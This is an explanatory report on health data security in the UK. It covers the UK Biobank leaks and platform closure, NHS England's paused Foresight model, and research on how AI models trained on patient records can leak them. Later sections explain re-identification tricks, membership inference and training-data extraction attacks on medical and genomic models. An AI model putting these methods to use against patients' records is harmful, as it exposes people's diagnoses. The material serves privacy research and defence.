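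Output checking would have caught a file with one row per participant. It also has to catch less obvious disclosures. Suppose a researcher exports the average of a blood measurement for 50 patients, which is 5.2, and then the average for the same group without its one patient over 90, which is 5.1. Neither average describes an individual, but the measurements add up to 260 for the full group (50 × 5.2) and 249.9 without the oldest patient (49 × 5.1), so that patient's result must be 10.1. A checker therefore needs to know what the researcher has already exported, as well as what is in the new file.

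UK Biobank knew about the gap, having agreed with NHS England and the government in 2025 that GP records would not go onto the platform until it had output checks. Ministers approved the transfer of those records in February 2026. In March, a month before the tip, medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) warned that the platform seemed to have no output checks and that nobody had independently assessed it against the Five Safes.

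UK Biobank had put off manual checks because it estimated they would need more than 80 full-time staff, and was buying an automated system instead. Even at £50,000 each, 80 people would cost only £4 million a year, compared with the £20 million the medical charity Wellcome gave to set up the platform. The delay is hard to defend because UK Biobank had accepted that GP records needed these checks, yet left the hospital diagnoses it already held without them for at least another year.

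### Copies that were already out

Checks on the platform cannot recover data that researchers downloaded before 2024. The committee counted about 1,500 institutions that had been allowed to download data. About 700 had not confirmed that they had deleted theirs, though their contracts had ended. Roughly 1,200 projects still legitimately held copies in April 2026, and the last were due to finish a year later.

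Even when an institution confirms that it has deleted the data, UK Biobank is relying on the institution's own statement. The contract lets UK Biobank audit deletion, and the committee now wants it to do so, starting with the riskiest cases. But as with ICE's Medicaid files, an auditor who examines the computers an institution declares can still miss a copy on somebody's memory stick.

Some copies became public when researchers shared their code. Journals commonly ask researchers to publish the code behind their results, and some uploaded a whole project folder to GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, with participants' data still in it. Other users could copy the folder before anyone noticed. By March 2026, according to medConfidential's *consolidated biobank questions* (2026), UK Biobank had no effective way to contact the researchers responsible and was sending legal takedown requests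 to the sites hosting the data. Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security* that the data had leaked publicly "hundreds of times in the past year".

When *The Guardian* reported on these leaks in March 2026, UK Biobank replied that researchers had posted de-identified data unintentionally. Its committee later added that it knew of only one participant whom a researcher or third party had re-identified, a volunteer who had cooperated with the newspaper. That may well be true, but a person who recognised a neighbour in a leaked file would have no reason to tell UK Biobank.

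### Who counts as an approved user

The insurance projects that caused the 2023 row had followed UK Biobank's rules, whereas the stolen logins and careless uploads broke them. UK Biobank had approved the companies, some of which were building tools to predict customers' risk of disease, and it regarded this as health research. Better security would not settle that dispute, because it is about what counts as a safe project.

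In October 2024 *The Guardian* reported that a network promoting race science, the discredited belief in a racial hierarchy of intelligence, claimed to have UK Biobank data. An undercover researcher from the anti-racism group Hope Not Hate had recorded its members discussing the data. In *A message to our participants* (2024), UK Biobank called the article "highly misleading and irresponsible". It said it had found no evidence that unapproved researchers had participants' records.

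Nobody has publicly proved that the network had copies. But UK Biobank's reply is less convincing now than it was in 2024. A list of approved researchers shows only who received copies directly from UK Biobank, and thousands of people could have passed one on. The charity learned about the Xianyu listings only because a stranger told it.

The committee acknowledges that approved researchers have also sometimes used the data for something other than the project they had described, including work that would not qualify as health research. UK Biobank made this harder to police in 2016 and 2017, when it began to accept exploratory projects. Until then, it had supplied specific data to answer a specific question. If a team has permission to look for any link between genes and behaviour, it is hard to say when the team has gone beyond its project.

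Few participants have withdrawn. By 22 May, 158 had confirmed that they were withdrawing because of the listings, fewer than one in 2,500 of those UK Biobank could contact. Most chose the "no further use" option. Earlier press reports about insurers had led to 31 withdrawals, and reports about researchers in China had led to 166. People may have stayed because they value the research, or because withdrawing would not recover the copies. About 57,000 participants had died and could not choose whether to withdraw.

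### Repairs and reopening

The committee made nine recommendations, and the board accepted them all. UK Biobank must stop downloads of individual records from the platform, remove as many old copies as it can, review its whole access process and set up a security team to look for misuse and leaked data. Outside specialists will test the security of UK Biobank's own systems, and UK Biobank will work with other studies to commission research on the risk of re-identification. The board will reconsider how much risk it will accept. The board must hear of serious incidents within 24 hours, and UK Biobank must be able to write to every participant on the same day. In April, emails to participants started going out five days after the minister's statement, and letters three days after that, so many people heard the news from the media first.

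UK Biobank's initial plan was much more modest. Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* reported in April that UK Biobank would limit the size of files leaving the platform and monitor exports daily. A size limit would have stopped bulk copying, but a determined thief could still have taken the data in small pieces. A list of 500,000 participant codes with a single diagnosis beside each takes up only a few megabytes, and someone could export one such list a day.

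It also told researchers to expect the platform back in early May. In the summer, *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026) announced a phased reopening from September, with no downloads at first. Staff would then check a limited number of results by hand, and an automated system would follow by early 2027, although the committee's more detailed schedule had it finished between April and June.

UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* listed three conditions for reopening the platform. Outside experts had to find it secure, the public bodies that supply health records had to approve, and each institution had to complete its training, annual reports and deletions. The last condition is useful because it gives researchers who want to regain access a strong reason to delete their old copies.

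The platform had not reopened by the end of September. On 22 October, Collins wrote that an independent security company had cleared it but that government approval was still outstanding, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news report. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a briefing on 16 December about the staged reopening and what they will be able to take off the platform.

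The closure has disrupted the work of researchers who did nothing wrong. On 23 April, UK Biobank stopped analyses partway through, and researchers wrote in about thesis deadlines and funded projects they could not finish. Every project will get a six-month extension. UK Biobank was not taking new applications during the closure, though it hoped to resume in late 2026. It also postponed its next data release to the first half of 2027 (UK Biobank, *When will there be any new data releases?*, 2026).

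### Research without copies

OpenSAFELY is stricter than an ordinary secure data environment because its users never see individual records. A team led by Ben Goldacre at the University of Oxford built it with partners in 2020 to study COVID-19, and in 2025 the government allowed its use for other research. Researchers use it to analyse the GP records of most people in England, which stay in the data centres of the companies that store them for GPs.

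A researcher using OpenSAFELY to study whether a blood pressure drug is linked to falls, for example, writes a program that selects the patients, defines a fall and compares the groups. The researcher tests it on dummy data, which have the same columns as the real records but made-up values. OpenSAFELY then runs the program on the real records, and the researcher can view the resulting tables on the secure server. Two trained checkers inspect anything the researcher wants to take off the server, and small counts must be hidden or rounded. OpenSAFELY publishes the code and a log of every run.

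A borrowed login would be much less useful here, because the person using it could submit a program to list patients but could not see the list, and the attempt would be recorded publicly. The system can also produce major research quickly. Within months of its launch, Elizabeth Williamson and colleagues had used it to study the records of 17 million adults and identify which were most likely to die of COVID-19.

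The main drawback of this design for researchers is inconvenience. They cannot scroll through records to see why a result looks odd. If half the clinics recorded weight in pounds and the dummy data contain only kilograms, the program may run without errors and give a wrong answer, and the researcher has to work out why from summaries. Researchers also have to wait for checkers to review each round of results. The design suits counts and standard statistics on coded records. It would be much harder to use for brain scans, which researchers often need to look at. Imaging researchers objected even to UK Biobank's platform because it lacked the tools they used.

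Federated analysis applies a similar idea to several custodians at once. Each keeps its own data, receives the same query and returns only a summary. Suppose three biobanks hold 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 people, with average blood pressures of 130, 135 and 140. If biobank *k* reports its number of people *n*ₖ and its average *m*ₖ, the coordinator can calculate the overall average:

(*n*₁*m*₁ + *n*₂*m*₂ + *n*₃*m*₃) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + *n*₃) = 137.5

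This is exactly what the coordinator would get from pooling all 100,000 records. More complicated statistics take several rounds. To fit a model of how smoking and age affect blood pressure, the coordinator sends out a first guess at the size of each effect. Each biobank calculates how the guess should change to fit its own participants better, and returns those few numbers. The coordinator adds them up, adjusts the guess and sends it out again, repeating this until the guess stops changing. For many standard models, the final answer also matches the one from pooled data, because the total adjustment is the sum of each person's contribution. DataSHIELD, a free program that European biobanks have used for more than a decade, works this way.

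The calculation is the easy part of a federated query. One biobank may record smoking as cigarettes a day and another as yes or no, and somebody has to make the two comparable without seeing the records side by side. Every custodian needs its own servers, staff and approval process, so a study has to wait for the slowest one. Someone who belongs to two biobanks may be counted twice. The summaries also need checking, because the trick with two averages works just as well on a federated query.

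OpenSAFELY and federated analysis would have prevented the Xianyu listings and the GitHub leaks, at least for research that can be done with them. They would not have prevented the insurance dispute, because a company could run an approved query and learn how to price its policies without holding any records, though outsiders could see the company's queries in OpenSAFELY's public log.

### New guidance on genomic data

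On 2 July 2026 the UK government published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), guidance for the holders of human genomic data that it funds. It covers how they should decide on applications, how researchers should get access, and what to consider when an applicant is abroad. According to the Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), the government expects major holders to use secure data environments, control international access and base their security on the Five Safes.

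Before the April incident, UK Biobank kept whole genomes on its platform and blocked their download. The sellers mainly offered diagnoses and other health information in ordinary tables. A custodian could follow the guidance for its genomes and still leave such tables as poorly protected as UK Biobank did, although in practice it would probably keep both in the same system.

UK Biobank had been encouraging Chinese researchers to apply, and held a meeting in Beijing in 2019 to do so. Stricter rules on foreign applicants might have kept out the hospitals in the Xianyu cases, but a British postgraduate could have borrowed a colleague's login just as easily, and researchers anywhere can upload the wrong folder to GitHub. Output checks work whatever the researcher's nationality, as long as someone makes sure they are in place. *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident*,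 from HDR UK, Britain's national institute for health data science, calls for independent oversight of how custodians protect data. UK Biobank expects its platform to be ready by the end of 2027 for NHS England to assess as a secure data environment.

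## Training AI on health records collected for other reasons

NHS England, which runs the health service in England, has its own secure data environment. In 2023 researchers began using it to train Foresight, an AI model, on the records of about 57 million people. No data had leaked, but NHS England paused the project in June 2025 after family doctors (GPs) discovered that the training data included records they had supplied for COVID-19 research.

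### Predicting the next event

Models like Foresight handle a medical history much as a chatbot handles a sentence. Software first turns each record into a list of codes in date order. Ann Marlow, the invented patient whose record appeared earlier in four versions, might look like this:

| Age | Event | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Born, female | Female |
| 56 | Type 2 diabetes diagnosed | E11 |
| 56 | Starts taking metformin | A10BA02 |
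| 61 | High blood pressure diagnosed | I10 |
| 63 | Goes to hospital with chest pain | R07 |
| 63 | ? | The model has to predict this |

Each code is a token, the unit that the model reads. During training, the model reads a history up to some point and gives a probability to every event that could come next. It then receives a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the event that really happened. If Marlow's next event was a heart attack and the model had given that a 2% chance, the penalty is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. Had it said 20%, the penalty would have been 1.6. For a whole history of events *e*₁ to *e*ₙ, the penalties add up to:

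−[ln P(*e*₁) + ln P(*e*₂ | *e*₁) + … + ln P(*e*ₙ | *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ₋₁)]

Here P(*e*₂ | *e*₁) is the probability the model assigns to the second event given the first. After each batch of histories, the training software changes the model's weights slightly to reduce the total penalty. The model learns the link between diabetes, chest pain and heart attacks because using that link lowers the penalty, and nobody specifies which diseases matter.

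Researchers then test the model on people whose data was not used to develop it. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), which describes a model trained on diagnoses from UK Biobank, used 70% of participants for training, 10% to choose between versions of the model, and 20% for the final test.

To predict Marlow's future, the software picks a next event at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the history and picks another. Repeating the whole process 1,000 times produces 1,000 possible futures. If 120 of them include a heart attack within five years, the estimated risk is 12%. The same 1,000 futures give estimates for stroke, depression and death without further training.

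### From two London trusts to 57 million people

Zeljko Kraljevic and colleagues trained the original *Foresight* (2022) on doctors' notes from two London hospital trusts and a set of American intensive care records. The national version, from University College London and King's College London, used coded data instead of notes. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports that this data covered more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types, dated between November 2018 and December 2023. According to Ball's *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (2025), the team used Llama 2, a language model that Meta lets others download and adapt. Amazon Web Services and the software company Databricks provided computing power but had no access to the data or the model, which stayed inside the secure environment.

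The researchers wanted the whole population so that the model would work for people missing from smaller datasets. A disease that affects one person in 100,000 has about 570 patients in England, but UK Biobank, with half a million volunteers, would include only about five.

The GP records came from a collection that began in 2020. The government legally required GPs to send NHS England their patients' coded histories, to be used only for COVID-19 purposes. Nobody asked the patients for consent, but the collection excluded those who had already registered an objection with their practice.

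A consortium of universities got access to these data to study COVID-19 and heart disease. The British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of HDR UK, ran the consortium and used its own board to approve new projects. Foresight was one of more than 100 projects that went through this board instead of NHS England's usual independent advisers, according to medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator.

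The researchers announced Foresight in May 2025, with enthusiastic quotes from two cabinet ministers. They said it could predict hospital admissions, heart attacks and new diagnoses. GPs' leaders learned from this publicity what their patients' records had been used for. The joint GP computing committee of the British Medical Association (the doctors' union) and the Royal College of General Practitioners asked NHS England to pause the work and report itself to the ICO. NHS England agreed to pause the work while its data protection officer reviewed the project (Digital Health News, *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025).

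### Were the data anonymous?

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, called the data "anonymised" in the announcement. NHS England more accurately called it "de-identified" in its case study. It had replaced names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers with a code for each person, but that code still linked all of a person's medical events and their dates.

MedConfidential used the example of a woman with three children to show how birth dates could identify someone in health records. About 1,500 women give birth in England each day, so knowing the date a neighbour had her first child narrows the search to about 1,500 people. If her second child could have been born on any of 1,000 days, only one or two of those women would match the second date by chance. The third date would almost certainly leave only the neighbour, and anyone who found her could read the rest of her medical history.

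NHS England's best reply is that only approved researchers could attempt this, in an environment where staff check everything that is taken out. That makes an attempt unlikely, and none of the critics has alleged one. But data can be safe without being anonymous. If the records were still personal data, NHS England needed a lawful purpose for each use, and the only one it had for the GP records was COVID-19.

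### Was it COVID research?

The project team knew that its use of the data was limited, since its slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), stated that the data were available only for research related to COVID-19 and that the model and its predictions were subject to the same agreement. NHS England's case study describes the aim as predicting health outcomes "following the COVID-19 pandemic" and lists uses beyond COVID-19 as future work.

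MedConfidential says that the May announcement barely mentioned COVID-19, and that officials edited web pages to stress the COVID-19 limit only after doctors complained. The researchers tested the model on "direct and indirect" outcomes of COVID-19. The pandemic disrupted every hospital in the country, so its indirect outcomes could include almost any illness, and arguably a late cancer diagnosis in 2022.

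The training itself is harder to defend as COVID research. Although the team could use the model only to study COVID-19, it trained the model to predict 40,000 types of event, most of them unrelated to the virus. A study of heart attacks after infection would have needed only a small part of the data.

The two sides also disagreed about whether doctors had been consulted. NHS England said that its GP advisory group, which includes members from both doctors' organisations, had reviewed the agreement with the consortium. MedConfidential searched the group's minutes and found discussions of the consortium in June 2020 and July 2021, but no mention of an AI model. Both accounts are probably right. Doctors' representatives reviewed the agreement two years before anyone started training Foresight under it, and they could not have known from a proposal to study COVID-19 and heart disease that it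 would lead to the model. Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the Royal College, said in its statement (RCGP, 2025) that GPs wanted to be sure nobody was using data "beyond its scope".

### Where Foresight stands

In June 2025 NHS England took away the consortium's power to approve its own projects and sent the pending ones to its independent Advisory Group for Data. By medConfidential's account of the minutes, the group declined to support most of them at first. Eight later passed review after revisions, and the group added that whoever was responsible for the data should make sure applications openly stated any plan to create a model. Foresight was not among the eight because nobody had submitted it.

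The ICO looked into the project but has said little in public. In September 2025, it withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight in response to a request, according to its disclosure log (ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025). The fullest account of its decision is in medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, a polemic by one of the complainants. medConfidential reports that the ICO held NHS England, not HDR UK, legally responsible for the data, so the complaint against HDR UK failed. It also reports that the ICO found the project had not followed NHS England's rules, but accepted NHS England's view that the project was COVID research.

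MedConfidential argues that HDR UK misled the regulator. It bases this on a preprint the researchers released in August 2026, which tells people who want access to the data to contact HDR UK's centre first. That instruction is weak evidence of who made the decisions. The centre's approval board is stronger evidence, although NHS England had allowed the arrangement.

According to the same preprint, the team had trained several versions of Foresight, including one on the full dataset, and calculated how well they predicted outcomes. The team had not yet asked to take any results out of the secure environment when the project was paused, so nobody outside can say whether Foresight works. The project was still paused in autumn 2026, and medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) says the investigation's report does not seem to be public.

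### Opening the pandemic dataset

While Foresight was on hold, the government was preparing to allow other research on the same GP records. In November 2025, doctors' representatives warned that this could damage patients' trust, and the health department replied that it would share data only with a patient's explicit consent (Digital Health News, *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research*, 2025). The health secretary, Wes Streeting, issued a direction in February 2026. In *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*, Gray (2026) explained to NHS England's board how the direction works.

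Since 10 February 2026, NHS England has had a legal duty to set up a service that passes GP records to approved studies for health research of any kind. It may send a study only its participants' records, and only if they explicitly agreed or, for people who lack mental capacity, if the law on capacity allows it. Outside researchers must use the records in a secure data environment. Three studies have applied: UK Biobank, Our Future Health, and Genomics England, a government-owned company that sequences patients' DNA. NHS England audited how each obtains consent, and a panel that included the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners was satisfied with the results.

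The scientific case for the change is strong. GPs treat many conditions for which patients never go to hospital, and UK Biobank (2026) expects the new records to double the recorded cases of some, including asthma, depression and dementia. Researchers who see only hospital records can mistake a person with mild asthma for someone without it. Participants had also given UK Biobank access to their medical records when they joined, some of them 20 years ago, but each GP practice was legally responsible for its own files, so UK Biobank had to persuade thousands of practices to release them. The direction moved that legal responsibility to NHS England.

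Critics object mainly to where the data come from. In its guidance, NHS England describes the service as "a new purpose for using data which is already being collected", but the government had told GPs and patients that those data were for the pandemic. medConfidential (2026) accuses Streeting of breaking that promise and predicts that governments will also break the promises they make in the next emergency.

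The promise matters little for a UK Biobank participant, because the direction gives researchers records that the participant already agreed to share. UK Biobank's volunteers make up less than 1% of the people in the dataset. Most of the others have never agreed to any research use of their GP records, and the direction does not release those records to anyone. The direction permits much less than MedConfidential suggests when it claims that the dataset is now open to anything the minister decides.

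Still, people outside the studies have lost some protection. A minister's direction limited the use of their records to COVID-19, and a minister has now shown that another direction can add a purpose without a vote in Parliament. The collection also now has a use that does not end with the pandemic, so NHS England is less likely to ever stop gathering everyone's records. NHS England could have avoided this by starting a separate collection for study participants only, which would have cost more but given researchers the same data and kept the original promise.

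UK Biobank is withholding the new records from its researchers until it has tightened its security, according to Pulse's *No new GP data to be shared by Biobank until security improved*.

### What other models have achieved

Approved researchers already train AI on UK Biobank's data. Artem Shmatko and colleagues described the best-known model, Delphi-2M, in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025). They trained it on the diagnoses, sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking of about 400,000 participants to predict more than 1,000 diseases.

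Delphi-2M also predicts when the next event will happen, by giving each possible event a yearly rate. If the rate for heart disease is 0.02 and the rates for all other events add up to 0.08, the total is 0.10 a year. The average wait for the next event is then 1 ÷ 0.10, or ten years, and the chance that it will be heart disease is 0.02 ÷ 0.10, or 20%.

To measure accuracy, the researchers took pairs of people of the same sex and similar age, one of whom went on to develop a disease, and checked how often the model had given that person the higher risk. Guessing would be right half the time. Delphi-2M was right about 76% of the time, averaged across diseases, for UK Biobank participants whose records were not used in training. Without retraining it, the researchers then tested it on the records of 1.9 million people in Denmark, where it was right about 67% of the time. This is good for a model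 trained without Danish records, though for many single diseases a doctor with a blood test would do better.

Delphi-2M also learned some patterns that came from how the data were recorded. UK Biobank has GP records for fewer than half its participants. Sepsis usually appears in hospital records, and the model predicted more of it for people whose other diagnoses also came from hospital records. More complete GP data should reduce this kind of error.

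Delphi-2M relied on two kinds of permission. UK Biobank's volunteers had given broad consent to health-related research, which easily covers predicting disease, even though nobody in 2006 could have foreseen this sort of model. The Danish records came from national registers, which Danish law lets approved researchers use without consent, and the people in them were not asked.

The largest models come from the United States. Epic, whose software many American hospitals use to keep patient records, runs Cosmos, a pooled dataset of de-identified records from more than 300 million patients. The health systems that contribute records elect a council to govern it. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) describes the first Curiosity models, which Shane Waxler and colleagues trained on the records of 118 million of these patients. They tested the models on 78 tasks, such as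 predicting a diagnosis or the length of a hospital stay. On most tasks, the models matched or beat models trained for that task alone. Accuracy improved predictably as the models and the dataset grew, which gives Epic a good reason to want more records.

*Curiosity-0826-4B*, a version from late 2026, has about 4.3 billion weights and can process twice as much of a patient's history at once as it could in the first phase of its training. It also now covers children and predicts deaths. Hospitals gave permission to use the records it was trained on. HIPAA does not require them to ask patients before sharing de-identified records, so a participating hospital's patients may have had their records used to train Curiosity without hearing of Cosmos.

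Of these models, Curiosity has the weakest consent, the most data, and is furthest ahead in published results. Foresight covered a population of 57 million but has published no results. A health system that respects the terms on which it collected its records will probably be slower than one with loose terms, at least until it asks for and gets permission to train models.

### One training run, many uses

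An ordinary study, such as the earlier example on sleep and dementia, needs only a few kinds of data. A committee can judge its question, and the team ends up with little more than the answer.

A team training a foundation model asks for as much data as it can get and has no single research question. The committee can approve the first use the team describes, such as predicting heart attacks. But a later user can use the same weights to estimate a person's chance of a psychiatric admission or an early death without going back to the committee. Researchers can also edit a patient's history to include a drug the patient never took, then compare the simulated futures with and without it, a method that *TWICE* (2026) describes for intensive care. An insurer would have to apply to study UK Biobank's records and defend its project as health research, but if someone gave it the weights of a model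 trained on those records, it could estimate its customers' risks without applying.

The weights are also easy to move. Researchers were able to test Delphi-2M in Denmark because they could take the model there while each country's records stayed where they were, which helped protect privacy. Delphi-2M's roughly 2.2 million weights, at four bytes each, make a file of about 9 megabytes, small enough to email. Curiosity's 4.3 billion weights would take up about 9 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a memory stick, and they summarise far more records than anyone could carry out of Cosmos by hand.

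Output checking does not work well for trained models. These models sometimes retain a particular patient's history, and a checker cannot detect this by reading billions of weights the way they can spot a count that is too small in a table. Deleting the original records also does not change the weights.

Foresight's team avoided these problems by agreeing to leave the model where it was trained. When NHS England paused the project, it could cut off access to the data, the model and its predictions together. Neither UK Biobank nor the American courts managed this with copied files. MedConfidential proposes a general rule that researchers test models inside the secure environment and take out only what they learn from them, such as which patients do better on a given drug.

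That would suit research, but the researchers and ministers who promoted Foresight also hoped it would help treat patients earlier. A GP would need a working model to get a prediction for a patient. NHS England would have to either send the weights to surgeries or bring each patient's current record into the environment and return an answer. The second option would keep the weights under control, but it would make a closed research system part of everyday care, with tens of thousands of new users.

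## What a trained model keeps of its training data

A model trained on de-identified records puts a patient at most risk when someone can tell who its output describes. Whether they can depends first on how easily people can be recognised in the records.

### Recognising people in records

A few hospital dates could identify a UK Biobank volunteer, just as three children's birth dates could identify a mother in English health records. The half a million volunteers were born over a span of about 400 months, so someone who knows a volunteer's sex and month of birth can narrow the search to about 625 records. If one volunteer in 100 goes into hospital in any given month, knowing the months of two hospital stays reduces the number of other volunteers who match by chance to 0.06 on average, so a record that fits almost certainly belongs to the volunteer.

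But an observer may not know whether the person joined. Only about one in 50 Britons of the right age did, so the chance that a randomly chosen woman's record is there is 0.02. A record that fits is therefore three times as likely to be a stranger's as hers. If the observer knows one more date, the expected number of strangers whose records also fit falls to 0.0006, and a match is right about 97% of the time. Real dates reveal somewhat less than this, because ill people go back to hospital repeatedly.

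Luc Rocher and colleagues made the same point in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets* (2019). They modelled how often combinations of traits occur and estimated that 15 demographic attributes would correctly single out 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. Their estimate counters custodians' argument that releasing only a sample protects people because a match might be somebody outside it. However, singling someone out this way requires knowing all 15 attributes, and few people know that much about a neighbour.

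In 2008 Nils Homer and colleagues showed that even a group's average genetic data could reveal whether a particular person was in the group. They compared the person's DNA with the group's average, and with the general population's, at many thousands of points. Each member pulls the group's average very slightly towards their own DNA. The pull is too small to see at one point, but it adds up across all of them. Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* that the method could detect someone who had contributed 0.1% of the DNA in a mixture, and that the US National Institutes of Health responded by restricting public access to such averages. It reopened access to most of them in 2018.

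In 2013, Melissa Gymrek and colleagues identified nearly 50 people from anonymous genomes. Surnames usually follow the Y chromosome down the male line, so the team looked up anonymous men's Y-chromosome markers on genealogy sites and found likely surnames. They then used ages and places of residence to find particular families. Police relied on the same link between surnames and Y chromosomes when they wrongly suspected Michael Usry.

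UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) describes the risk of identifying someone from genetic data as relatively small in practice, because a researcher would need a comparable sequence from another source with a name attached. That underrates genealogy, which can identify someone through a cousin's DNA. For years UK Biobank let researchers download genotype data, which resemble the file from an ancestry test. It has been more careful with other details, withholding rare occupations and hospital names, and by default it blurs the faces in brain scans. Scans may still be recognisable in other ways, and The Week's *Can AI identify you from medical images?* (2026) reports a warning in *npj Digital Medicine* that AI models for medical imaging could let people re-identify patients.

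The committee also complained of "a lack of hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" in research on re-identification. The criticism is fair, because the famous studies show that skilled researchers can re-identify people, but not how often anyone else tries or how often they would pick the wrong person. The committee wants new research to take account of the latest AI models, which could make it much easier to search social media for clues about thousands of people.

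### Memorisation and membership

The committee saw "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce those records. A model can do this only if it has memorised them, which means it has retained particular records as well as general patterns.

Suppose a team trains one model on everyone's records and another on everyone's except Ann Marlow's. Both learn that diabetes and chest pain often precede a heart attack. If the model trained without her record puts her chance of a heart attack at 2%, and the other puts it at 20%, the difference comes from her data. A common history makes little difference, because thousands of other records contain the same patterns. With a rare history, the model may reduce its training error only by learning that patient's record. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, a review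 of healthcare applications, notes that language models memorise rare sequences at much higher rates than common text. A model may need to memorise some records to do as well as possible on unusual cases.

Membership inference works because models tend to be slightly more confident about records they trained on. An outsider who already has a patient's record can judge from the model's confidence whether that record was in the training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* that if everyone in the training data had a certain disease, learning that a patient was among them reveals the diagnosis. Membership reveals very little for a model like Foresight, which was trained on the records of almost everyone in England. The danger there would be that the model reproduced the contents of a record.

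### Tests on health records

In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough published attempt to extract patients' histories from a health-record model. They tested EHRMamba2, whose training data is a public dataset of American hospital records, so they could compare its output with the original records. They gave it varying amounts of a patient's history and had it generate the rest hundreds of times.

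When the model was given more of the history, its output was closer to the real record, but the best matches were mostly routine blood tests with normal results. The team then removed every code directly related to a sensitive condition and counted the patients for whom the model still generated that condition in more than 30% of its attempts.

| Sensitive condition | Share of patients who had it | Patients flagged from demographics alone | Patients flagged from 50 codes | Share of those flags that were right |
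|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 5% | 0 | 23 | 41% |
| Substance abuse | 7% | 0 | 162 | 58% |
| Mental illness | 6% | 0 | 202 | 72% |

A model that correctly guesses a diagnosis may have inferred it from the patient's other medical details rather than remembered it. The model predicted HIV for a patient whose blood test showed very few of one type of immune cell, and a doctor would have suspected the same. Inference was a less obvious explanation for a 48-year-old with a history of falls, for whom the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its attempts from little evidence. To separate inference from memory, the team changed patients' ages and ran the model again. In the examples they describe, predictions stayed much the same for people of similar ages, which suggests that the model was using general patterns.

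That is reassuring but not conclusive, because changing the age might not affect the output of a model that had memorised the patient's unusual run of codes. A better check would compare the model with one trained without that patient's data. The team also found no statistically significant sign of training-set membership among 10,000 records, but this result was an average and came from only one model.

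In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) trained 200 models on random subsets of patients for each of seven clinical datasets. They then compared the models trained on a given patient's data with those that were not. Averaged over all records, membership inference did little better than guessing, but for a few patients it was almost always right. In the emergency department data, some patients remained exposed even when the attacker knew only basic facts such as their age, sex, symptoms and vital signs.

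Larger models made this worse. In a set of skin images, about one patient in ten was exposed to near-perfect attacks on the largest model, compared with none on the smallest. The effect was weaker in a much bigger set of chest X-rays. Among the most exposed 1% of the emergency records, Medicaid patients appeared more than twice as often as expected from their numbers, and Black patients 31% more often. Federated analysis would not have helped, because the attack works on the finished model regardless of where the records were kept.

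Memorisation can also harm patients when nobody attacks the model. Germany's breast screening programme uses AI trained on 1.2 million of its own mammograms, so women whose old scans helped to train the model come back to be assessed by it. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such overlap using heart traces, chest X-rays and emergency records. When a patient returned with a new illness, models trained on their earlier records were more likely to miss it than models trained without those records. Training on the earlier records had biased the predictions towards the patient's previous state of health.

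Most of the shifts were small, though some exceeded 70 percentage points, and a few appeared in heart traces recorded more than 25 years after the patient's last training record. The number of missed diagnoses was modest, and all were simulated. The result is still awkward for custodians, because the obvious remedy is to have a doctor read returning patients' scans without the model, and the clinic can't easily identify those patients once the custodian has removed the names.

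### Tests on DNA

Genomic language models learn to predict the next letters of DNA. Nemecek and colleagues added 100 made-up sequences to small training sets, trained four models on them, then checked whether the models could complete each sequence from its start. Evo, the largest, recovered all of the sequences in the three sets based on real genomes, even those included only once. Another model, DNABERT-2, recovered about one in seven. The researchers deliberately used small training sets, which make memorisation more likely, and used no patients' DNA.

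Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*, studied the released version of Evo 2, a genomic language model, without retraining it. They recovered stretches of its training data up to 5,000 letters long, the longest they tried to extract. This DNA came from viruses that infect bacteria and from plasmids, small loops of DNA found mainly in bacteria. Related organisms share long stretches of DNA, so a match doesn't prove that the model memorised the sequence. Of the 22 matches that passed the strictest filters, 11 remained after the team excluded near-identical sequences, and four remained under a tougher standard.

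It would probably be harder to identify someone from human DNA. Two people's DNA differs at roughly one letter in 1,000, so a 5,000-letter stretch would contain about five differences, but identifying someone takes several hundred. A shorter stretch could still reveal a rare mutation that causes disease, and the person's relatives might carry it too.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person from a model, whatever method they use and whatever else they know. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that are identical except that one includes a particular person's data. A training procedure *M*, which involves some randomness, is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible models,

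P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*)

Under ε-differential privacy, adding or removing one person's data can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, so seeing the model can multiply an observer's odds that the person was in the data by at most e^ε. If an insurer thinks there is a 1% chance that a customer's record was in a cancer dataset, the odds are 1 to 99. At ε = 1, they can rise to at most 2.72 to 99, a probability of about 2.7%.

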